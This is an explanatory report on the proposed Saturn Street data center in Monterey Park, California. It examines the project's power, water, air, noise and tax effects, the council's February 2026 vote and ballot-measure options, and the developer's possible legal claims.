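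Shaolei Ren's comparison with 40,000 homes implies that each home uses about 10,950 kilowatt-hours a year, which is close to the national average. Californian homes use much less, roughly 6,000 to 6,500 kilowatt-hours, partly because the climate is mild and many homes heat with gas. At that rate, 438,000 megawatt-hours a year would supply 67,000 to 73,000 homes, compared with about 20,000 households in Monterey Park.

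Opponents may have understated how much electricity the project would use compared with the city's homes. In a guest opinion, Je-Show Yang put its demand at 1.7 times the city's total residential use. That would be right only if the average Monterey Park household used about 12,800 kilowatt-hours a year, twice what is typical in California.

The data center would have added little to the region's electricity use, raising Los Angeles County's by 0.64%. Kimley-Horn's study also gave 0.64% as the project's share of demand in Southern California Edison's territory, but the study's figures for Edison work out to 0.4%. The consultants called the increase "negligible".

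The study cites a 2018 state forecast that electricity demand in Edison's territory would rise by about 8 million megawatt-hours between 2024 and 2030. The data center alone could have accounted for 5.5% of that increase.

Mayor Elizabeth Yang told ABC7 that residents were also worried about blackouts. Edison had studied the connection and confirmed that it could supply the project from two existing substations, Mesa and Newmark. That makes a local shortage unlikely, though it doesn't show how the region would cope if many projects like it connected at once.

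### Electricity bills

Many residents expected the data center to raise their bills. In a February letter to the council, which the City of Monterey Park (2026) published, an Alhambra resident wrote that data centers "drive up costs of electricity and water". After the developer withdrew, an organizer for the environmental group Food & Water Watch still argued that such projects "will only raise our electricity bills" (*In Massive Victory, Community Stops Monterey Park Data Center*).

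The developer told ABC7 that there would be no "pass-through costs or increases to electricity rates for Monterey Park residents", and that it would pay for the project's entire "dedicated energy distribution system".

The developer could not guarantee part of that promise, because the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator, decides how much Edison may collect from its customers and how to divide the total among households, businesses and industry. Edison doesn't set separate household rates for each city, so a data center in Monterey Park would affect bills there much as it would in Long Beach or Santa Barbara.

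Edison spreads costs across about 5 million customer accounts, which limits how much one project can raise the average bill. For illustration, if the data center had added $10 million a year to the costs that other customers cover, they would have paid an average of $2 more per account per year.

The data center could instead have lowered other customers' bills. Much of Edison's spending goes on poles, wires and substations, which cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. A large customer that runs day and night helps pay for them, and if it pays more than it adds to Edison's costs, everyone else pays slightly less. Edison had already enlarged the Mesa substation, so a new customer there would have helped pay for existing capacity.

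Bills rise when a utility has to build power lines or buy scarce power for new customers and their rates don't cover the cost. They can also rise if a utility builds for a data center that closes early or never reaches its expected size. The developer would have removed some of this risk by paying for its own substation and connection, but that would not have covered any new power plants or long-distance lines the region needed.

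Some of the alarm about bills came from other parts of the country. In the mid-Atlantic states and parts of the Midwest, utilities pay for reserve power through auctions run by the grid operator PJM, and forecasts of data center growth helped drive auction prices to record highs in 2024 and 2025. California has no such auction, so data center growth would not raise Edison customers' bills in this way.

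The residents' argument is stronger for data centers as a group. Dozens of 50 MW projects, or a few of 1,000 MW, could require major new investment, and state rules would determine who paid for it. Monterey Park could refuse to host a data center, but its residents would still share the cost of any that Edison connected elsewhere.

### Water

Opponents most often cited a figure of 12 million gallons of water a year. The figure comes from the city's study, and almost none of that water was for cooling, although World Ecology (2026) described it as the amount "required to cool down servers".

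Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating large amounts of water. The air-cooled chillers planned for Monterey Park work more like large refrigerators and release heat through fans. Fuscoe Engineering's *Water and Sewer Infrastructure Assessment Report* (2024), an appendix to the city's study, describes the water needed for cooling as "negligible".

Fuscoe's estimate for the whole site was 33,031 gallons a day, or about 12 million a year. It breaks down as follows:

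| Use | Gallons per day |
|---|---|
| Landscaping | 14,151 |
| Offices, support areas and corridors | 10,798 |
| Data halls | 3,299 |
| Electrical substation | 2,880 |
| Electrical and mechanical rooms | 1,903 |
| Total | 33,031 |

Most of these numbers are too high. For everything except landscaping, the engineers multiplied floor area by a standard rate for a roughly similar kind of building. They treated the data halls as warehouses and the substation as a service station. Their estimate for the offices works out to 415 gallons a day for each of the 26 workers, which is not believable. The developer's own engineer expected the data halls to use 124 to 207 gallons a day, not 3,299.

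The city also estimated that water use at the site would rise by only 3,962 gallons a day. That figure is low because the engineers subtracted 29,069 gallons a day for the existing property, about half of it for the vacant office building. Without the subtraction for the vacant building, the increase would be up to 18,880 gallons a day, or 6.9 million a year. The real increase would probably have been well below 18,880 gallons a day, since the estimate for the new building is inflated.

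Even the full 12 million gallons would have been about 0.4% of the city's expected water supply in 2025. Shawn Igoe, the public works director, said the data center would not raise residential water bills, according to a San Gabriel Valley Tribune report cited by Streetsblog LA, and these figures support his statement. Food & Water Watch's description of such projects as "water intensive" doesn't fit this one, at least on site. The project would also have used water indirectly elsewhere, because some power plants use water to generate electricity.

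Residents also worried that "forever chemicals", long-lasting fluorinated compounds, could get from the cooling system into groundwater. Some common refrigerants are forever chemicals or break down into them. Leaked refrigerant mostly escapes into the air, but rain can later bring the residues down. The city's study is of little use in assessing this risk. It estimates that refrigerant leaks would have the same warming effect as 0.1 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, which is equivalent to leaking about 70 grams of R-134a, a common refrigerant. That is hard to believe for a building with 23 large chillers. Kimley-Horn may have counted only the ordinary air conditioning and refrigerators.

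### Air pollution

Diesel exhaust contains fine soot, which can cause lung cancer and heart disease, and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Meredith Stevenson, an attorney at the environmental group Center for Biological Diversity, told ABC7 that backup generators can cause similar harms. The harm from this project would have depended on how often its generators ran, how clean they were and how close people lived to them.

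The nearest homes were about 65 feet from the edge of the site, according to the city's study. People's Tribune reported only that the nearest home was less than 500 feet away. The region's air already fails state or federal standards for ozone and fine particles.

The generators would have run during power failures and for testing. In its noise analysis, the city assumed that operators would test one generator at a time, once a month, for 15 to 30 minutes, or three to six hours a year for each generator. In its energy and climate calculations, it assumed up to 50 hours a year each for testing and maintenance. At 50 hours each, 14 generators would have burned about 199,000 gallons of diesel a year. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, the regional regulator, would have set the actual limit in its permits.

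Yet the city left the generators out of its table of daily pollution from the finished building. The table covers traffic, landscaping equipment, paint and consumer products. It gives a total of 0.25 pounds of nitrogen oxides a day, far below the 55 pounds that the air district treats as significant. The city said it omitted the generators because power failures were "speculative" and the district's permits would control emissions from testing.

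Neither reason is convincing. The developer was planning for long power failures, though they may be rare, with a full day's supply of diesel. Testing was certain to happen, and for their climate calculation the consultants had already estimated how many hours it would take and how much fuel it would use.

The missing emissions could have been large. Federal rules allow emergency generators of this size to emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour. At that limit, one 4 MW generator at full power would emit about 56 pounds in an hour, nearly all of it nitrogen oxides. One generator could therefore pass the district's daily threshold in an hour. Twelve of them powering the building during an outage would emit about 680 pounds an hour.

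These are worst cases. Operators often test generators for less than an hour and at partial power, and modern exhaust treatment can remove about 90% of the nitrogen oxides. With clean engines and short tests on separate days, the project might have stayed well under the threshold. The air district could also have required cleaner engines than the federal minimum. But the council could not have told from the city's table which case applied.

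The study has the same gap on cancer. Kimley-Horn calculated that diesel exhaust from two years of construction would add at most 2.49 cancer cases per million people exposed, below the air district's limit of 10. It did not calculate the risk from the decades of operation that would follow, saying the district would require that calculation before allowing the generators to run. The district might well have protected the neighbors, but they would probably have seen its analysis only after the council had voted.

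The omission matters more if the project grew to 24 generators, as later reported. If each were the original size and ran for the same 50 hours, testing would burn about 341,000 gallons of diesel a year.

The city estimated that the data center would cause greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 85,309 metric tons of carbon dioxide in its first year, roughly as much as 18,500 typical cars emit in a year. About 97% would come from power plants elsewhere that generate its electricity. The estimate seems to assume cleaner electricity than Edison was supplying when the consultants did their work. At Edison's 2022 emissions rate, the electricity alone would account for about 110,000 tons.

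The city found the project's emissions acceptable because the project was consistent with local and state climate plans, not because the amount was small. If California meets its goal of carbon-free electricity by 2045, those emissions would fall to about 2,200 tons a year, nearly all from the generators.

### Noise

Residents disagreed about whether to believe the developer's promise to keep noise at ordinary commercial levels. Mark Rudholm had called data centers quiet, but Robert Castro, a retired ironworker who lived within a mile of the site, told the council that backup generators sounded like jet engines.

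They were partly talking about different machines. The chillers would run day and night, and the generators would run only occasionally. The city's study covers the chillers in some detail and assumes they would all run at full capacity around the clock, behind a 16-foot sound barrier on the roof.

Under the city's rules, noise from such equipment must not exceed the existing background level at nearby homes. The consultants expected 50 decibels at the houses to the west, where the background level at night was 54. The project passed, but with no margin at the houses to the northeast, where they expected 56 decibels and the background level at night was also 56.

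Residents could still have heard a difference even though the project passed. Two sounds of 56 decibels together make 59, an increase the study describes as barely perceptible. The standard scale for measuring noise also gives less weight to low-pitched sounds, such as the hum of large fans, so they can bother people more than other sounds with the same reading. Noise at the northeastern houses was already at the limit, so a larger building with more cooling equipment could have exceeded it.

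The consultants' noise model included daytime tests of the two generators closest to homes, and they found that noise would stay within the city's limits. They did not model a power failure because generators are exempt from those limits in an emergency.

Construction would have been louder. The study gives a maximum of 67 decibels at the houses to the west, below a federal guideline of 80. But the consultants measured the distance from the middle of the site, 530 feet from the houses. At 65 feet from the machines, the same formula gives about 85 decibels. That is a worst case, because not all the equipment would have worked at the edge of the site at once, but the houses nearest the boundary would still have had some days much noisier than the study's maximum. The city exempts daytime construction from its noise limits.

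### Tax revenue and jobs

Money was the best argument for the project. The developer said it would generate more than $5 million a year in tax revenue, according to LAist. That would be about $82 per resident if the city received all of it. The data center would also have cost the city little to serve. The study predicts only 52 vehicle trips a day and 0.18 tons of trash, and the building would have brought almost no new residents who needed schools or parks.

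The city might not have received all of this revenue. California's basic property tax is 1% of assessed value, shared among the county, schools, the city and other local agencies. A building and servers worth $500 million would produce $5 million a year in total, which is plausible for a data center of this size. For the city's share alone to reach $5 million, the property would have to be worth several times as much, or the city would need other income from the project, such as sales tax on new equipment or payments in a development agreement.

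Tax revenue would also have varied from year to year, depending on how fast the developer's clients filled the building and how often they replaced their machines. The clients would have owned most of the servers, and computer equipment loses value quickly. A development agreement could have guaranteed the city a minimum payment, but the city and the developer never finalized one.

The project offered few permanent jobs, with at most 26 workers a day on nearly 16 acres. The city assumed the developer would hire them locally. The unions wanted the 200 or more construction jobs, but one speaker at the February meeting pointed out that these were temporary, according to a machine-generated summary from City Council Transcripts.

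What the city would have given up depends on what else could go on the site. An office building the size of the existing one could hold roughly 800 workers, at 250 square feet each, and the site's parking lot has 847 spaces. But companies have shown little interest in Saturn Park, where more than 70% of properties were unoccupied in 2024. Saturn Street can carry up to 40,000 vehicles a day but, according to the study, carries only 889.

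The city has blamed remote work since the pandemic for the area's "decline in occupancy and utility", People's Tribune reported. But 1977 Saturn Street emptied in 2016, before the pandemic, so remote work can't be the whole explanation for that property. Paul Isozaki, a resident, told the council in February that neighbors had earlier organized to stop a transplant center there, which the city had been ready to approve (City Council Transcripts). This is one opponent's account, but it suggests that neighbors would fight other kinds of projects too.

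Few other uses of the site would bring the city as much as $5 million a year. Cities in California generally receive 1% of taxable sales, so a 200,000-square-foot shopping center with annual taxable sales of $400 per square foot would bring in about $800,000 a year in sales tax. Apartments would generate property tax but also add people who use city services. Many residents wanted housing, shops or public space on the site for reasons other than revenue, and those uses would have brought more people and local spending to Saturn Park.

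If the developer's figure was correct and the money would have gone to the city, the ban costs the city revenue. Any loss is hard to estimate because the developer's figure was never tested and no other developer had made a firm offer for the site, so for now the city collects tax on an empty building.

### What a full environmental report would have added

Yang called the mitigated negative declaration "a procedural shortcut", but it is legal, and other cities have used it for data centers. The City of San José's *STACK Data Center Expansion Project Initial Study* (2020), for example, led to one. A court would have rejected Monterey Park's declaration, however, if challengers had made a "fair argument" that the project might do significant harm.

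The generators were the weakest point in Monterey Park's case for using it. An opponent with an air quality expert could have estimated their emissions on a testing day, and if the estimate was over the district's threshold of 55 pounds, the city would have had trouble defending its decision in court. Night noise, which had zero margin, was another possible ground for a challenge, especially after the building grew by 13%. Water was a much weaker ground, although campaigners talked about it at least as much.

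The city could have settled these points in an environmental impact report (EIR). It would have had to describe the current project, including the number and type of generators, and address their emissions and the health risk to neighbors. It would also have had to consider ways to reduce the harm, such as cleaner engines, shorter tests or a different location for the generator yard.

Opponents argued in their Action Network petition that the developer could not be trusted to conduct an environmental impact report (EIR) "in secrecy" and called for public oversight.

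An EIR doesn't always end the argument, either. In March 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) criticized a draft EIR for a project in Placer County, in northern California, that included data centers. The group argued that the analysis of the data centers' nitrogen oxide and soot emissions was inadequate, which is close to the main objection in Monterey Park.

Pressure during environmental review can still improve a project. In Pittsburg, near San Francisco, the same group reached an agreement with the city and the developers of another data center. The agreement provides for rooftop solar panels, zero-emission construction equipment and recycled water for cooling, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Agreement Secures Renewable Energy, Recycled Water for California Data Center*. Monterey Park might have obtained similar terms, though recycled cooling water would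 have done little for an air-cooled building.

An EIR would have done less to settle the arguments about money. California's environmental law covers physical changes to the environment, so the city would not have had to work out the effect on electricity bills or check the $5 million figure. For that, the council would have needed a separate financial study or firm commitments in the development agreement.

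The developer withdrew its application before anyone completed an environmental impact report (*Data Center Developer Withdraws Monterey Park Proposal*, Colorado Boulevard, 4 April 2026). The fullest public analysis of the project is still the 2024 study of the smaller building, which had 14 generators.

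## What did the council decide on 4 February 2026, and what were the alternatives?

On 4 February 2026, the council told staff to look into ways of banning data centers throughout Monterey Park, including a ballot measure, and to return with options on 4 March. It did not ban data centers or put a measure on the ballot that night. The developer had promised a full environmental study, but the council did not wait for it. Many people on both sides disliked the idea of a public vote. Most opponents of the data center wanted the council to ban it directly, and the unions wanted no decision until there was an environmental impact report (EIR).

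### The agenda item

Council member Vinh Ngo proposed, as item 9.A, that the council have the city manager and city attorney prepare a ballot proposition to ban data centers citywide and allow housing in Saturn Park. According to the machine-made transcript from City Council Transcripts, Ngo introduced the item by saying that residents seemed to want no data center and that about 86% of Saturn Park had been vacant for seven or eight years.

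The Saturn Street project was not on the agenda, and Mayor Elizabeth Yang told the audience that the council could not discuss it. Several speakers asked the council to reject the project immediately, but California's open-meeting law prohibits a council from acting on items it has not listed in advance.

Thomas Wong could take part in item 9.A because city attorney Karl Berger considered it a general policy matter. Berger said a state body had advised that Wong could not participate in decisions on 1977 Saturn Street, but he did not think the advice covered this item. The transcript garbles the body's name, but Berger probably meant the Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces conflict-of-interest rules.

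Nearly 80 people had asked to speak, and the comments ran past 11 p.m. The council voted twice to extend the meeting and decided item 9.A just after midnight. It finished the rest of its agenda near 1 a.m., De Anda reported.

### What the council voted for

Accounts of the vote differ. Streetsblog LA reported that the council approved a motion to draft ballot language. The machine-written summary above the transcript adds that staff were to prepare an environmental impact report for the measure, but nobody asked for one. Berger said only that the wording would need some environmental review and that he could not yet tell how much.

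Before the council debated the item, city manager Inez Alvarez narrowed it to asking staff to explore possible wording for a ballot measure and bring it back in March, rather than placing a measure on the ballot. When Yang later described the item as an instruction to prepare a proposition, Ngo corrected her, saying "explore options" was "the key word". Berger said he understood it the same way. Yang then asked staff to collect residents' views on the wording.

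Wong moved to "adopt staff recommendation with the direction that we've provided to staff". Jose Sanchez seconded the motion, and all five members voted for it. The motion doesn't spell out the recommendation or the direction, so its meaning depends on the discussion before it. The City of Monterey Park gave a similar account the next day, saying that staff would study zoning rules that the council could adopt itself, a possible ballot measure, and more housing in Saturn Park.

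Staff were already working on a zoning ban. On 21 January the council had told them to prepare rules against data centers for a public hearing before 7 March, according to the City of Monterey Park's *Monterey Park City Council Adopts Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The agenda for 4 February mentioned only the ballot measure, and some speakers thought the council was dropping the zoning ban and leaving the decision to voters. Wong told them that nothing had changed since January and that the ballot measure was an additional option.

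### Why opponents of the data center disliked a ballot measure

The most common worry about a ballot measure was the developer's money. "I feel a ballot measure is very risky," said Carrie, the resident and former deputy city attorney who had challenged the draft moratorium in January. She expected the developer to spend heavily on a campaign, and pointed out that most voters did not live near Saturn Street. The developer had hired the public affairs firm Actum in early January, and by February had a website, social media advertisements and people going door to door. Emily Chu, who had helped start the campaign against the data center, asked what the council would do to counter the developer's publicity.

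Carrie also doubted that voters could check the company's claims. The environmental documents were long and technical, and English was not the first language of many residents.

Others objected to the delay. Many speakers assumed that the vote would be in November, nine months away, which would give the developer more time to advertise. Casey Wong, a political organizer and former resident, said people were already busy responding to immigration raids and feared that federal agents would be near polling places. She also said that children, green card holders and residents of neighboring Montebello would have no vote. Samuel, an Australian who lived in Ngo's district, said he paid taxes in Monterey Park but could not vote.

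Some residents thought the council should decide the matter itself. Harrison Kwok asked whether the council needed the public's input when about 200 people had come to each of two meetings to oppose the project.

But some opponents of the data center were open to a vote. Brian Merck, who had suggested one in January, argued that the developer's money would count for less in a small city where people knew their neighbors. Hrag Balian, Chu's husband, said he could support a ballot measure if it was the best option and did not include housing. His online petition had almost 5,000 signatures by then, nearly 2,000 of them from Monterey Park residents. Jesse Damon, the public health researcher who had hosted Ngo at his home, was not looking forward to a ballot fight but wanted to keep every option available. He asked for a town hall meeting on the wording before it went to print.

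The 88% vote for the ban in June is weak evidence that the fear of the developer's money was exaggerated. The developer had withdrawn its application two months earlier, so it had much less reason to fight the ban than if the project had still been active.

### Why supporters of the project disliked it too

The unions called a ballot measure premature. Diana Limon of the electricians' union, IBEW Local 11, said an environmental impact report (EIR) would give the council the best basis for a decision. Jorge Hernandez, from the same union, promised to accept the outcome: "If the EIR shows problems, that's that." Xochimilco Medrano, who represented ironworkers, suggested regulating data centers instead of banning them, and negotiating benefits for the community.

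Godfrey Wachira of the labor coalition CREED LA complained that opponents had demanded an environmental impact report and, now that the developer had agreed to one, wanted a ban. Steven Kung, a leading opponent, replied that CREED LA had itself sent the city about 40 pages of criticism of the project. Wachira had already acknowledged that the coalition "started as doubters" but said it changed its mind after studying the details.

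The developer did not want a public vote either. Fabian Nunez of Actum told the audience that the measure was not the company's idea, but said that voters were the final judges in a democracy. His colleague Laziza Lambert said that, by the company's own count, it had visited more than 250 businesses and met hundreds of residents, most of whom wanted the EIR to go ahead. Felicia Marquez, a resident who had also been visiting local businesses, said nobody she met there had heard of the project.

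Wachira was right that the campaign's demands had changed. But the council had never promised to allow the project if the EIR was favorable, and it could reject data centers in a dense residential city whatever one study found. The unions also wanted the EIR finished, which would probably have required the council to lift the moratorium or make an exception.

### The proposal to repeal Ordinance 2253

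Carrie offered the most detailed alternative. She wanted the council to repeal Ordinance 2253, the 2024 law on data centers in Saturn Park. Several later speakers supported her, and Balian called repeal the shortest path to a ban.

She argued that the ordinance had been invalid from the start because it conflicted with the general plan. On adopting the ordinance, the council had found it consistent with the plan's policies on land use and environmental justice. Carrie read some of those policies aloud, including supporting sustainable practices, limiting exposure to pollution, and reducing the environmental burdens on low-income and minority residents. Yet in the same ordinance, she said, the council had described data centers as "energy hungry land uses". In her view, data centers worked against the policies the council had cited in their favor.

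The legal rule she relied on comes from *Lesher Communications v. City of Walnut Creek* (1990), in which the California Supreme Court held that a zoning ordinance that conflicts with the general plan is invalid when it is passed. But a conflict is hard to prove, because general plans contain many competing policies and courts usually accept a city's judgment about how to balance them. Monterey Park's plan also called for new technology businesses in Saturn Park. State law generally allows only 90 days to challenge a new zoning ordinance in court, and this one was more than 14 months old.

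The time limit did not prevent the council from repealing the ordinance itself. Carrie thought repeal would also be safer than a ban, because the council could say it was correcting an invalid law rather than singling out one applicant. She acknowledged that repeal would not keep data centers out of other parts of the city.

Balian also argued that two earlier measures had made data centers illegal in the business park until the council allowed them in 2024. He said that in the 1990s voters had approved Measure D, which prohibited harmful noise, fumes and vibration there. Measure JJ then set the area aside for innovation and technology in 2020. Berger replied that Measure JJ had replaced Measure D, though the council had kept as much of Measure D's wording as it could.

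Berger advised against repeal. He pointed out that the developer had originally applied to build a "data processing facility". Without Ordinance 2253, he said, the city would have to argue with each applicant over whether a data center belonged in that older category.

Keeping the ordinance also left residents a way to overrule the council. If the council approved a development agreement, residents would have 30 days to collect signatures for a referendum, a public vote on whether to keep the decision. Berger said he had seen voters in other cities defeat projects this way.

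Berger's concern about the older category was reasonable, because a developer could have quoted the city's 2024 environmental study, which used the two terms interchangeably. But his warning applies more to a simple repeal than to Carrie's proposal. She had asked the council to keep a definition of data processing facilities consistent with the existing one, which covers only sites of less than an acre. The 15.8-acre Saturn Street project would then have fit neither category. Berger did not address that part of her proposal.

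He may also have overstated the risk of repeal in this project's case, since the council could still have refused the project a conditional use permit, though on narrower grounds.

### Comparing the four routes

The council could ban data centers by ordinance, repeal Ordinance 2253 or put its own measure on the ballot. Residents could also start an initiative. The times in the table run from the February meeting. The times for repeal and the initiative are estimates because nobody tried either.

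| | Council ordinance | Repeal of Ordinance 2253 | Council-sponsored measure | Citizens' initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Council | Council | Council proposes, voters decide | Residents propose, voters or council decide |
| Time needed | About 11 weeks for the urgency ordinance; 4 months for an ordinary one | 2 to 4 months | 4 months | Probably until November for a public vote |
| Signatures | None | None | None | About 3,300 |
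| Review under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) | Applies, but a ban may be exempt | Applies, but repeal may be exempt | Applies, but a ban may be exempt | None |
| Who can reverse it | A later council | A later council | Voters only | Voters only |
| Legal exposure | Claims that the ban violates the developer's property and other rights; claims of council bias | Disputes over what counts as a data processing facility | Same claims as for an ordinance, plus a possible CEQA lawsuit over the measure | Claims over the developer's rights, but less scope to allege council bias |
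| Coverage | Whole city | Saturn Park only | Whole city | Depends on the wording |

An ordinance appeared to be the quickest route, though only by a small margin. The council passed its urgency ban on 20 April. It adopted the ordinary version on 6 May, which would have taken effect on 5 June under the usual 30-day rule, three days after the election. A zoning ban would therefore have been no faster than the ballot measure without the four votes needed for an urgency ordinance.

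An ordinary ordinance might also have led to an expensive campaign. The developer could have paid people to collect signatures for a referendum against the ban. If it had gathered enough, the ban would have been suspended until the council repealed it or the public voted.

Carrie preferred an initiative because it might have produced a lasting ban without a public vote. Once enough voters have signed a petition for an ordinance, a California city council can adopt it unchanged instead of sending it to the ballot. The California Supreme Court decided in *Tuolumne Jobs & Small Business Alliance v. Superior Court* (2014) that a council can adopt such an ordinance without environmental review. Later councils cannot repeal it without voter approval. For opponents who feared the developer's money, an initiative was a serious alternative to Ngo's proposal.

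For an initiative, residents would have had to publish a notice, wait for the city attorney to write a summary and then collect signatures on paper. Balian's online signatures would not have counted, and the local ones came to only about 60% of the number needed anyway. The deadline for the June ballot was 6 March, 30 days after the meeting, so an initiative could not realistically have met it.

The council might have been able to adopt an initiative without a public vote only if the initiative was limited to a zoning ban. An initiative to change the land use element would probably have had to go on the ballot.

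Wong and Berger told residents they could start a petition. Yang asked which measure would prevail if residents and the council each put one on the ballot. Berger called this "a bar exam question" and said the answer would depend on the wording and timing.

The council-sponsored measure needed no signatures and could go on the June ballot, but the council would not see the options until 4 March, two days before the deadline. When a lawyer asked on 5 March for changes to the wording, Berger replied the next day that the council had no time to reconsider it.

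Besides being harder to repeal, a measure in the general plan's land use element had a legal advantage. The developer argued that its data center was consistent with the general plan, and it could have kept arguing this if the council had only changed the zoning. Amending the plan would remove that argument for future applications.

The council eventually used two of the four routes. On 4 March it put a measure on the June ballot and told staff to bring back a zoning ban before the election, according to City Council Transcripts (2026). It budgeted $210,000 for the election and $100,000 for expected litigation, according to the machine-written digest *Monterey Park, California*. The city filed an environmental notice for the measure on 10 March, according to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *2026 Environmental Document Filing Fee Cash Receipt* (2026).

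The ordinance could protect the city if the measure failed or a court struck it down, and the measure could stop a later council from repealing the ban on its own. Chu had asked for a similar combination on 4 February, when she told the council to pursue other solutions while it drafted a measure.

### What the council members said

All five members voted for the motion, but for different reasons.

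Ngo defended the proposal by saying that both sides' dislike of it was a sign that it was the right place to continue the discussion. That does not follow, since their objections were almost opposite. He also said he wanted every resident to have a voice. He still did not say outright that he opposed data centers, and Balian accused him of opportunism for proposing a ban without taking a position.

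Wong, who raised the possibility of a June vote, wanted the council to have as many options as possible. His "overriding concern" was the empty buildings in Saturn Park. He said the office market was weak and that ruling out data centers would leave few realistic uses except fairly dense housing.

Sanchez was the clearest supporter of a ban. He favored exploring every way to achieve one and thought a measure shaped by the community would last longer. He worried about pollution, water use and long-term effects that nobody yet understood. Balian had reminded him that he had voted for Ordinance 2253, and Chu pointed out that Ngo, Wong and Henry Lo had too. Yang was the only council member who had not voted for it.

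Lo said California's environmental laws were strict but had not caught up with data centers, so cities had to set their own standards. He asked the council to consider supporting SB 978, a state bill on data centers. He also asked whether there would still be public hearings on detailed rules if voters approved a measure. Berger said new land use regulations always required hearings.

Yang's main concern was a lawsuit. The developer's lawyer had sent the council a letter that afternoon threatening legal action, and Berger had answered it within two hours. Yang warned that a wrong move could put the city in court against "a billion dollar corporation" at taxpayers' expense. She believed that the more the council left to residents, the easier its decision would be to defend. She was partly right, because a public vote makes it harder to blame a ban on biased council members, but voters have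 to respect the developer's constitutional rights just as the council does.

### How the housing question was dropped

The housing part of item 9.A began in January, when Wong asked staff to look again at housing in Saturn Park. The zoning there already allowed some developments combining homes and businesses. Berger explained that if the council allowed more types of housing on its own authority, someone might challenge the change as inconsistent with the land use element. The voters could remove that risk by amending the element. Since a lasting ban on data centers also required an amendment, putting both questions on the same ballot made some sense.

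Putting data centers and housing in a single measure was much less popular. Dave Jones, who had lived in the city for more than 45 years, said that combining them would confuse people and "not give you a true vote". Someone who opposed both data centers and dense housing, for example, could not have expressed both views with one vote. Christine Rodriguez worried that people would vote for housing without thinking about data centers. Carrie supported more housing in Saturn Park but wanted a separate measure for it.

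Many of the written comments were versions of a form letter, which at least 18 people sent to the council on 2 and 3 February, according to the file published by the City of Monterey Park. The letter supported every option that would lead to a citywide ban and asked the council to remove housing from any ballot measure. The senders, some of whom lived in nearby cities, were therefore more open to a public vote than many of those who spoke at the meeting.

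Merck wanted to keep the two questions together. He said the state required Monterey Park to plan for 5,200 new homes between 2021 and 2029, compared with about 770 in the previous period. He warned that apartment buildings would replace houses in existing neighborhoods unless the city found somewhere to put the new homes. He also thought that if Saturn Park stayed empty, the city would eventually become desperate enough to accept another unpopular project. Sanchez shared his concern about the housing target, but neither he nor Wong insisted on a combined measure.

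The council left the matter open on 4 February, and the next day the city still listed housing as a possible part of the measure. In a letter included in the City of Monterey Park's *02 18 2026 Written Communications* (2026), a resident urged the council to stand firm against the developer's legal threats and looked forward to seeing the final text on 4 March.

By then the measure no longer included the housing question. The title of the council's resolution, the City of Monterey Park's *A Resolution Adding a Proposition to the Ballot Prohibiting Data Centers* (2026), mentions only the ban. Public opposition to a combined measure is an obvious reason for the change, but environmental review probably mattered too. The city could argue that a ban on data centers would not cause any construction, which it could not easily have argued about new apartments. It also had only a month to prepare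 the measure.

The council returned to housing in July, when members supported putting a separate measure on the November 2026 ballot to allow housing on vacant commercial and industrial land, according to Govly's *MPK City Council Meeting, July 15, 2026, 6:30 p.m* (2026). Like the data center ban, the measure would amend the land use element.

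## Could the developer have won a lawsuit?

The developer probably could not have won the right to build the data center or a large award of damages. It had no permit and no signed agreement with the city, and California law generally lets councils and voters change land use rules until a developer has one or the other. The facts best supported its complaint that the city had aimed a supposedly general ban at a single company. Its best chance of a court order was probably a narrow challenge to the moratorium, but winning that would only have restarted the paperwork. Its weakest claim would have been that it already had a right to build. No court ruled on any of this, because the developer withdrew its application within two months and apparently never sued.

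### The letters of 4 February

At 3:34 p.m. on 4 February, James Pugh of the law firm Sheppard Mullin emailed the council a letter objecting to item 9.A, the proposal for a ballot measure. The developer preferred not to litigate, he wrote, "but the city's actions are forcing the issue". City attorney Karl Berger replied the same afternoon. He complained that the city had posted the agenda the week before and that Pugh had left the council no time to absorb his arguments. The City of Monterey Park published both letters, which make these main points:

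| Claim | Pugh's argument | Berger's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Council members' statements to the press, contacts with opponents and public comments showed they were no longer neutral | The council may set policy for a whole category of land use, apart from any one application |
| Taking of property | A ban would take the developer's property without compensation, and a long moratorium could do so by itself | No direct answer |
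| Arbitrary action (substantive due process) | The council changed its position because of public pressure and against the evidence | The project needs legislative decisions, with which courts are unlikely to interfere |
| Unfair procedure (procedural due process) | The city created roadblocks and delay and acted in bad faith | The developer asked for the delays itself, and will get a fair process if the project returns |
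| Unequal treatment (equal protection) | The city has only one data center applicant, so its general rules are a pretext | The rules apply to data centers generally |

Pugh was partly preparing for a later lawsuit. In California, people who sue over a land use decision can usually raise only issues that someone raised with the city at or before the public hearing. The City of Monterey Park (2025) had warned of this in its notice of the November hearing on the project. Pugh's subject line accordingly included the words "Preserving Legal Issues for Record".

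He had little to sue over that day, because the council had not yet banned anything and courts usually wait for an actual decision.

Pugh repeated his claims at the meeting and accused the council of "following mob rule", according to the machine-made transcript from City Council Transcripts. He also endorsed a complaint by the first speaker, Paul Isozaki, that the city had a history of abusing its power. Isozaki opposed the data center, and one of his examples of abuse was that the city had made deals with the developer behind residents' backs. Berger told the council that Pugh's claims were "misinformed and misleading" and said little else.

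### Did the developer already have a right to build?

Most of the developer's claims would have been much stronger with a vested right, which lets a developer finish a project under the old rules after the government changes them. In California, a developer normally gets one by doing substantial work and taking on substantial liabilities while relying in good faith on a permit.

The leading case is *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), which concerned a large housing development in Orange County. Avco had the right zoning, an approved subdivision map and permission to grade the land, and had spent more than $2 million on the tract. Then a new coastal law required another permit. The California Supreme Court held that Avco needed the new permit because the county had not yet issued any building permits.

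The Monterey Park developer was much further from a vested right than Avco. It had bought the property for $39 million, according to CoStar News, and paid for plans and studies, but the city had approved nothing. Money spent on land does not count as work done under a permit. Similarly, the city's zoning rules for Saturn Park, as published by Zoneomics, exempt a building from new development standards only if it already existed or the city had issued a permit for it.

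Pugh argued that the data center fit both the general plan and the zoning code's list of permitted uses. The claim about the general plan was reasonable, since the city had reached the same conclusion in a 2024 study. But the list Pugh relied on was out of date, because after November 2024 the code allowed data centers "only with a development agreement". In any case, owners have no general right to keep their existing zoning. The same chapter of the code prohibits any use that causes noise, fumes or vibration that may harm the city's residents, so the council could have questioned even a permitted use.

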